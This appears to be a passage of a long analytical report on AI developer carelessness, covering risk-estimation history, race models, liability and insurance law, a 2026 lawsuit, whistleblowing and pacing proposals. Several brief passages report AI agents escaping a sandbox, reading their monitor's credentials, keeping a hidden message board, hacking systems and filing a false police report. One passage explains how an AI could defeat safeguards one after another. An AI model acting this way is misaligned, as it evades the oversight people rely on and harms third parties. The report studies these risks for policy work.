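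Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used 30 years of flight experience to estimate the risk at each stage of the program. The estimate for the first flight was 1 in 12, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). Hamlin found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after the two accidents had revealed its main causes. At a constant risk of 1 in 12, NASA had only about a 12% chance of flying safely 24 times in a row, as it did before Challenger. These estimates rely on later flight experience, so nobody could have calculated them in 1985.

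Benjamin and colleagues therefore made a fairer comparison, between the true risk and what a thorough analysis at the time would have found. They estimate that the true risk just before Challenger was about five times what such an analysis would have given. They also compared early rockets' initial risk from all causes with the risk from known causes. The total was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet family that includes Soyuz, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure. It was about three times the known risk for the American Atlas, which had a somewhat less hurried start, and almost equal to it for Delta. This pattern fits the idea that production pressure hides dangers, but three rocket programs are a small sample, and Delta's designers had already learned from the failures of its predecessor, Thor.

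Nuclear power shows a similar gap. The first full risk analysis of US reactors predicted one core meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years. When Benjamin and colleagues wrote, there had been three worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. They attribute two of the three to factors the analysis had left out, namely poor control-room instruments at Three Mile Island and the operators' actions at Chernobyl.

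When careful analysts in these industries overlooked something, the true risk was typically three to ten times their estimate. The factor of 130 in the Tarn model looks high by comparison, although the shuttle managers' estimate was too low by a factor of about 1,500. How much to add for carelessness depends on who made the original estimate and what they included. Someone who has learned from an industry's past accidents has already counted some of its carelessness, so adding the full amount would count that part twice.

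The same carelessness that makes an accident more likely can also lead an organization to underestimate the risk, as it did at NASA. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) explain in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* that NASA required outside analysts to use its own experts' opinions as data. Those experts put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 without any formal analysis, so the studies concluded that NASA would lose a shuttle only once in several thousand flights. Feynman suggested that NASA's managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect their funding, or may have sincerely believed their own numbers because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

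The O-ring damage shows how a near miss can be counted as evidence of safety instead of risk. Hot gas had eroded a ring to a third of its radius, and because a ring had failed in a test only after losing a full radius, officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The beam was not designed to crack, so the crack means that the design has failed, not that two-thirds of the safety margin remains. Paté-Cornell and Dillon mention a later analysis showing that the near misses before Challenger could already have indicated a much higher risk.

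### Putting managers into the calculation

Traditional risk analysis adds up the ways in which a machine can break. Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996), in *The SAM Framework*, criticize it for leaving out why people make the mistakes that break it. Their alternative, whose name stands for system, actions and management, has three steps:

1. Analysts work out how the physical system can fail and how likely each failure is.
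2. They identify what operators do that makes each failure more or less likely.
3. They trace those actions back to management decisions about hiring, training, budgets and deadlines.

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, illustrates the method with an oil tanker that loses power and drifts onto rocks. To use invented numbers, suppose a well-run tanker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing power on a voyage, and its crew then fails to control the drift 1 time in 10. The chance of running aground is 1 in 10,000. An owner who cuts the maintenance budget and hires cheaper officers might raise the first two figures to 1 in 200 and 1 in 4, which makes the chance of running aground 1 in 800. A traditional analysis would treat the engine failure and the crew's mistake as unrelated, but tracing both to the owner's decision shows that saving money raised the risk more than twelvefold.

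Paté-Cornell's study of anesthesia suggests that looking only for shocking misconduct may miss most of the carelessness that matters. She studied anesthesia because hospitals worried about doctors who abused drugs or alcohol. The risk of death or brain damage was about 1 in 10,000 operations, and her model suggested that such abuse contributed little of it. Distraction and gaps in competence among ordinary, sometimes well-regarded doctors mattered more. She estimated that periodic recertification would lower the risk by 23 to 29%, annual simulator training by 16%, closer supervision of trainees by 14% and shorter shifts by 6%. These figures come from a model that relies partly on expert opinion, not from hospitals that tried the changes.

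Organizational fixes can also be cheap. In *Organizational Aspects of Engineering System Safety*, Paté-Cornell (1990) estimated that better design reviews could improve the reliability of one common type of offshore oil platform as much as extra steel would, for about a hundredth of the cost.

Her best-known study concerned the roughly 25,000 tiles that protected the shuttle from heat on its return to Earth. She and Paul Fischbeck estimated in 1993 that the tiles accounted for about a tenth of the total risk, and that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of that share. One danger was that insulation might fall off the external fuel tank and hit them. Marshall managed the tank and the Kennedy Space Center maintained the tiles, so the people who could prevent the damage did not have to repair it. One reviewer rejected the study for lack of data, because no shuttle had yet been lost to falling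 insulation. NASA adopted some of the study's recommendations but did not improve how the insulation was attached. In 2003 falling insulation destroyed Columbia, though it struck the edge of the wing rather than the tiles.

These estimates don't give a general figure for how much risk comes from human failings. The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* criticizes an oil-spill study for assuming that human error causes 80% of the risk. An investigator who goes back far enough can trace almost any failure to a human decision, and the share of risk attributed to human error varies widely between systems. The claim that 99% of Tarn's risk comes from carelessness has the same limitation. It depends on the four safeguards and the numbers chosen for them, so it is not an estimate for the AI industry.

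### When carelessness is a choice

The mixture model doesn't explain why Tarn is careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which developers choose how careful to be. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

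Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large µ means talent matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/µ. But it already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and in that case it is now less safe, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

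s = µ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader needs only to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is full. The leader can set its level of precaution at s = 0.3, because the runner-up could overtake it only by giving up all precautions, which would make disaster certain. If the leader took more care than that, the runner-up would have a reason to cut its own precautions and overtake it. The winner therefore takes fewer precautions when the race is closer.

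The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk falls when teams are less hostile to each other and when cutting corners on safety gains them little. It usually rises with the number of teams. Surprisingly, it also rises when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. Without that information, a team has to choose a level of safety that suits an average race. If it knows it is weak, it takes more risks to compensate, and if it is leading but knows a rival is close behind, it becomes less cautious to stay ahead. The risk is always lowest when teams have no such information, but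 which kind of information is more dangerous depends on the model's other parameters.

It is hard to say which column describes frontier developers. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 effectively didn't know even their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies now publish test scores for every major model and can see roughly who is ahead. They still don't know how far they are from building the most dangerous systems, so they are somewhere between the extremes.

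Each team in this model knows the risk exactly and accepts it because of what its rivals might do. This behavior is close to recklessness, since no team overlooks the danger or gets used to it. The model also shows how competent, well-informed companies could take few precautions even if none of them wanted a disaster.

### What the models leave out

The race model assumes that a team with s = 1 is perfectly safe, so h is zero. Adding h would raise the risk without changing the teams' behavior, because it reduces the value of winning and the loss from lower safety in the same proportion. With h at 50%, the 33% in the table becomes 67%. The teams would race just as hard because they cannot stop in the model. The model also leaves out regulators, lawsuits and customers who prefer a reliable product, any of which could help a more careful company win. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that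 real teams would have uncertain information and different levels of enmity, and might adjust their precautions gradually.

In the Tarn model, carelessness weakens every safeguard equally, but Feynman found that NASA was careless in some areas and careful in others. The shuttle's programmers checked their flight software step by step, and then a separate group looked for faults in it as a suspicious customer would. He judged this work to be "of the highest quality", although the same organization had accepted damaged O-rings. If a careless Tarn neglected only two of its four safeguards, the overall risk would be about 0.045%, four or five times the careful figure instead of 130 times. An auditor who found one badly run safeguard would need to check the others before assuming that they were neglected too.

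The model also treats each safeguard as a passive barrier that holds or fails by chance, but a capable AI system might look for the weakest one. After OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox, they read the credentials for the tool that was supposed to monitor them. If getting past one safeguard helps a system disable the next, the failures are linked even at a careful company, and the starting estimate of 1 in 10,000 is too low.

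The most important missing number is the chance of carelessness. The 10% used here is not based on data, and the evidence about AI companies is too sparse and uneven to provide a better figure. But a reader would have to be more than 99.9% sure that Tarn is careful before the estimated risk from carelessness fell below the 1 in 10,000 estimated for a careful Tarn, and very little that a company publishes about itself could justify that confidence.

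## What each view implies for liability, regulation and research

If outsiders can't rely on a company's own assurances that it is careful, they need ways to make it careful or to limit the harm when it isn't. Lawsuits, inspections and research address different causes of accidents, so the best remedy depends on why one expects developers to fail.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for the harm it causes only if it took less than reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays regardless of fault. The Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that both rules can produce the right amount of care. If $30 million of precautions would halve Tarn's chance of causing a $10 billion accident, from 2% to 1%, they would prevent $100 million of expected harm, so Hand's formula would require them. Taking them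 would free Tarn from all liability under a negligence rule and reduce its expected damages by $100 million under strict liability. Under either rule, a company that calculates correctly and can pay its debts will take the precautions.

The rules differ over the remaining 1%. Even if Tarn is careful, it still causes $100 million of expected harm, and under a negligence rule the victims bear that harm because any accident would be an honest error. If the model is worth $90 million to Tarn, Tarn keeps $60 million after paying for precautions, so it releases the model even though society loses $40 million overall. Strict liability would charge Tarn for the harm and make the release unprofitable. Negligence law therefore encourages people to take care in a dangerous activity without limiting how much of it they do.

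People who think even careful developers would fail have little use for a negligence rule, because they object to the decision to build. Current US law does not count refraining from building or deploying an AI system as a reasonable precaution, as the law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He wants courts or legislatures to apply strict liability to some AI harms, as courts already do for abnormally dangerous activities.

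Strict liability also encourages kinds of care that a court cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. An equivalent for an AI company might be how seriously staff take an alert when they have already had three that night.

Neither rule has much effect on a developer that has drifted, because liability changes what an accident would cost the developer but doesn't correct its underestimate of the risk. If a run of safe launches has convinced Tarn that the chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000, it will expect $30 million of precautions to save it at most $1 million.

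### Losses larger than the company

Companies can also cause more harm than they can pay for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who risks causing $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the liability as if it were only $30,000.

The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because taking proper care removes the liability instead of only making it less likely. If Tarn has $2 billion in assets, strict liability gives it too little reason to spend $30 million on precautions, since they would reduce its expected payments by only $20 million. Under a negligence rule, Tarn would take the precautions, because skipping them would expose it to $40 million in expected damages.

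| Tarn's assets | Does it take the precautions under strict liability? | Under a negligence rule? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Yes | Yes |
| $2 billion | No | Yes |
| $1 billion | No | No |

If the potential loss is large enough, both rules fail to motivate expensive precautions but still motivate cheap ones. A company with $1 trillion to lose has a strong financial reason to spend $30 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of ruin by one percentage point. But it has too little reason to accept a year's delay that costs $100 billion, even if the delay would save other people far more.

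Legislators could require developers to buy insurance, so that they pay for expected losses in advance through premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that this would have to be compulsory because a company gains nothing by insuring against debts it would never have to pay. But Shavell warns that compulsory insurance can make companies less careful if the insurer can't tell how careful they are, because they then no longer have even bankruptcy to fear. An insurer can check fairly easily whether a power company has installed a safety device, but not how well it trains its operators. Insurance is therefore a better remedy for skipped precautions than for drift.

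Insurers also have limited funds. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends following the nuclear power industry by holding only the developer strictly liable, up to a cap that insurers can afford to cover. A cap limits what the developer can lose, just as a lack of assets does, but the paper argues that a higher cap probably wouldn't increase spending on safety against rare disasters much. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes making the government the insurer of last resort, but concedes that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either.

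### Charging for catastrophes in advance

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil discusses his proposal to make developers pay for the risk of catastrophes that have not happened. If an AI system causes compensable harm of a kind that could signal something much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly the cost of the harm they expect to cause.

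Suppose, using invented figures, that a type of failure produces 10,000 survivable accidents for every catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. A court would add $1 billion to the damages for each survivable accident. The break-in at Hugging Face is the sort of case Weil has in mind, since it did limited damage but involved AI agents escaping their developer's control. For extinction, valued as before at $80 quadrillion, the same method gives $8 trillion per accident, which no company could pay. Weil would also require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, so that a cautious insurer could refuse to cover a reckless project.

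US law does not currently allow this. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and that no court has based them on harm that never occurred. He thinks legislation is a more likely route than a court ruling. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* objects that his proposal might violate constitutional due process and that courts would struggle to identify which small harms go with which large risks. It also objects that developers would find it hard to tell from the damages what they should do differently.

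In replies to comments on his summary, Weil accepted another objection, that the scheme would work poorly if developers expect few small accidents before a large one. It is therefore a poor answer to Bostrom's treacherous turn. It fits better with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that small failures will force developers to improve, because it makes those failures much more expensive. Weil also agreed that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. To address this, he would award the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk.

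Ramakrishnan, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability "directly addresses the core policy problem", which is that developers impose risks on other people. This argument is strong when the developer understands the risk and can pay for the harm. Regulators have the advantage when the developer has misjudged the risk or could not pay, because they can act before anyone gets hurt.

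### The suit to stop the leading developers

A court can also act before the harm by ordering a company to stop. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a judge in San Francisco for an order barring five companies from developing or deploying new AI models. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and the defendants as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The suit is at an early stage.

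The nonprofits argue that the companies have violated California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. They say the case affects them directly because they have had to divert resources from other work to address these dangers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists incidents in which AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

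The nonprofits combine two views in the dispute over AI risk. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they argue that nobody has a reliable method for controlling these systems. They also allege that the developers know this and continue anyway, which amounts to an accusation of recklessness. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". They also cite a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

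An order to stop would work even against a company that could never pay for the damage. It would also stop both careful and careless developers, which makes sense if care is not enough or if a court cannot tell them apart. But it would cover only five companies, and Yudkowsky expects somebody else to build the same thing soon afterward. The suit could also discourage candor, because if estimates like Amodei's become evidence against the companies, a prudent lawyer will advise executives to stop making them.

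### Blame and honest reports

Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of safety engineering for software-controlled systems, thinks looking for someone to blame makes the next accident more likely. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of her lessons to AI, ending with "Blame is the enemy of safety." On this view, investigators should ask how the whole system, including its managers, rules and commercial pressures, produced the accident.

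Dobbe illustrates a related lesson with the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Most journalists focused on the test driver, who had been looking at her phone. US investigators named her inattention as the probable cause but also criticized Uber for poor risk assessment and for failing to supervise its test drivers or stop them from becoming complacent. Firing her would have left the next driver working under the same conditions.

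Blame also discourages people from reporting problems. Dobbe lists three common reasons why staff don't use reporting systems: the systems are confusing, nobody follows up, or people fear that someone will use the report against them or a colleague. OpenAI's staff noticed the problem in May, when they saw the agents' message board, and the company's main failure was in what happened next. A promise not to punish anyone would not have been enough unless it was also somebody's job to follow up.

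Sidney Dekker, who wrote about drift, proposes a compromise called a just culture. Staff can report mistakes safely, and dangerous conduct goes through a fair process that is separate from performance reviews and open to appeal. Organizations usually apply the idea so that it protects honest mistakes but not recklessness. Under such a system, the on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue on June 27 would explain what they knew and thought, and would probably face no punishment. An executive who had read a specific warning and overruled it would not be protected.

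This compromise suits the view that sound organizations drift, because most of the people involved believe they are acting safely and have useful things to report. It helps less against an amoral calculator, a company whose executives already know about the danger. Protecting the employee but not the company is one way to serve both purposes, since an engineer who reports a fault keeps her job while her employer still pays for any harm.

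The company would then have its own reason to hide the report. Suppose disclosing a near miss costs a company $20 million in fines and delays, while concealing one costs $500 million if the regulator finds out. If the chance of discovery is 2%, the expected cost of concealment is $10 million, and an amoral calculator keeps quiet. If letting employees go safely to the regulator raises the chance to 10%, the expected cost rises to $50 million and the company discloses. Weil's punitive damages could encourage concealment by making disclosure more expensive. If a disclosed accident costs $1 billion and the chance of discovery is 10%, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $10 billion to make disclosure the cheaper choice.

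Whistleblowers also need more than a just culture within the company, because they are often accusing the people who run it. Dekker warns against letting the top of the organization decide who will judge a case. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff in the fall illustrates his concern, because the company judged its own accusation against them. An appeal to someone outside the company would have given other employees more reason to trust the outcome. Protection should also cover people who raise the alarm in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

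### Which rules would bind an indifferent developer

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for frontier developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". This is close to the view that carelessness is the main danger, and his proposals follow from that view. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei thinks self-regulation is not a complete solution, because one company that doesn't go along with the others could put the public at risk.

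So the proposals should be judged by what they would do to the worst developer.

| Proposal | Effect on a developer that has drifted | Effect on an indifferent developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments before training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | May prompt a fresh look at old assumptions | Small, unless someone checks them and concealment is costly |
| Evaluators inside the company, with access much like an employee's | Large, since newcomers notice what staff have got used to | Moderate, since they can see a danger but not stop it |
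| Testing by a government agency or licensed outsiders, with government power to block releases and training | Large | Large, if the government uses the power |
| A waiting period before a much stronger model can help build its successors | Gives people time to notice problems | Slows it down, but cannot make it use the time well |

His fifth principle is to limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he would have an agency block models that reach certain capability levels without matching safety measures, an approach he now prefers to limiting computing power. This would also bind indifferent developers and reward companies that do the safety work.

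The other measures would have little force without the power to block models. Amodei had earlier compared outside evaluators to bank supervisors, and Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November proposals partly answer him, since they would let the government stop a model that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". They are also stronger than the bill Anthropic had been circulating in October, both on blocking models and on licensing evaluators. OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day calling for shared limits on capability, but an indifferent developer could ignore those limits because, as Parekh notes, the leaders proposed no government role or means of enforcement.

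Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first, but Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculates that if AI escapes human control after six more generations of models, six waits of 14 days will delay the escape by 84 days. On the same assumption, the proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 360 to 540 days.

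Häggström thinks both periods are nearly worthless compared with stopping, and he is right if careful developers are bound to fail. If developers can learn from small failures, the longer period is much more useful. OpenAI took eight weeks after the first sighting of its agents' message board to give a public account of what the agents had done, and a 14-day wait would have ended long before then.

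Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. It helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. That figure doesn't measure how serious the issues were, but it suggests that even a company with a large safety staff leaves a lot of ordinary work undone when it hurries.

Amodei differs from Weil on liability. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he supports holding companies responsible when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", even if they have complied with every regulation. This negligence rule would leave victims to bear the cost of honest errors, so under Amodei's approach regulators would have to prevent the accidents that Weil wants developers to pay for.

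### Research that a hurried company will use

If carelessness causes most of the danger, a modest precaution that nearly every company adopts can reduce risk more than an excellent one that few will pay for. Suppose there are ten equally dangerous companies. If only one pays for an ambitious method that removes 90% of its risk, the industry's risk falls by 9%. If eight adopt a cheap method that removes 30% of theirs, the industry's risk falls by 24%. Cheap methods include sandboxes that are secure by default, monitoring that comes switched on, tests that run overnight, and the low-effort measures available to Shlegeris's ten worried employees.

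The comparison changes if a regulator can require the ambitious method, because all ten companies would then use it and the risk would fall by 90%. People who expect strong regulation therefore have more reason to fund expensive research than people who expect companies to choose for themselves. Cheap methods also tend to fail together, as Dung and Mai argued, so combining them may protect less than it appears to.

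Research can also affect who counts as negligent. Tarn could call its blackout an honest error only until somebody published a two-week test for the behavior that caused it. If a researcher then cuts the test to two days, skipping it becomes even harder to justify. For this purpose, a precaution has to be well known and easy to verify as well as cheap, since a court or an auditor will need to establish whether the company took it.

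None of this helps much if the problem is too hard for anyone to solve in the time available. Easy precautions would then delay a catastrophe at best, and ambitious research would need far more time than developers in a race would have. Häggström compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is no substitute for stopping the car. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. For someone who believes it is impossible, the most useful technical work would be detecting secret training runs, because a halt fails once one capable developer can secretly ignore it.
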